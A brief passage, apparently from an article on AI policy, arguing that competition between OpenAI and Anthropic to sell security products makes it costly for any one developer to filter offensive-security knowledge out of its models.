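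However, it has become more expensive for one developer to filter when others don't. Ben Moshe expected developers to have little reason to keep offensive knowledge in their models, but OpenAI and Anthropic now compete to sell security products to customers who need that knowledge. A developer that filtered all its models would lose some of those customers to competitors whose models still had it.
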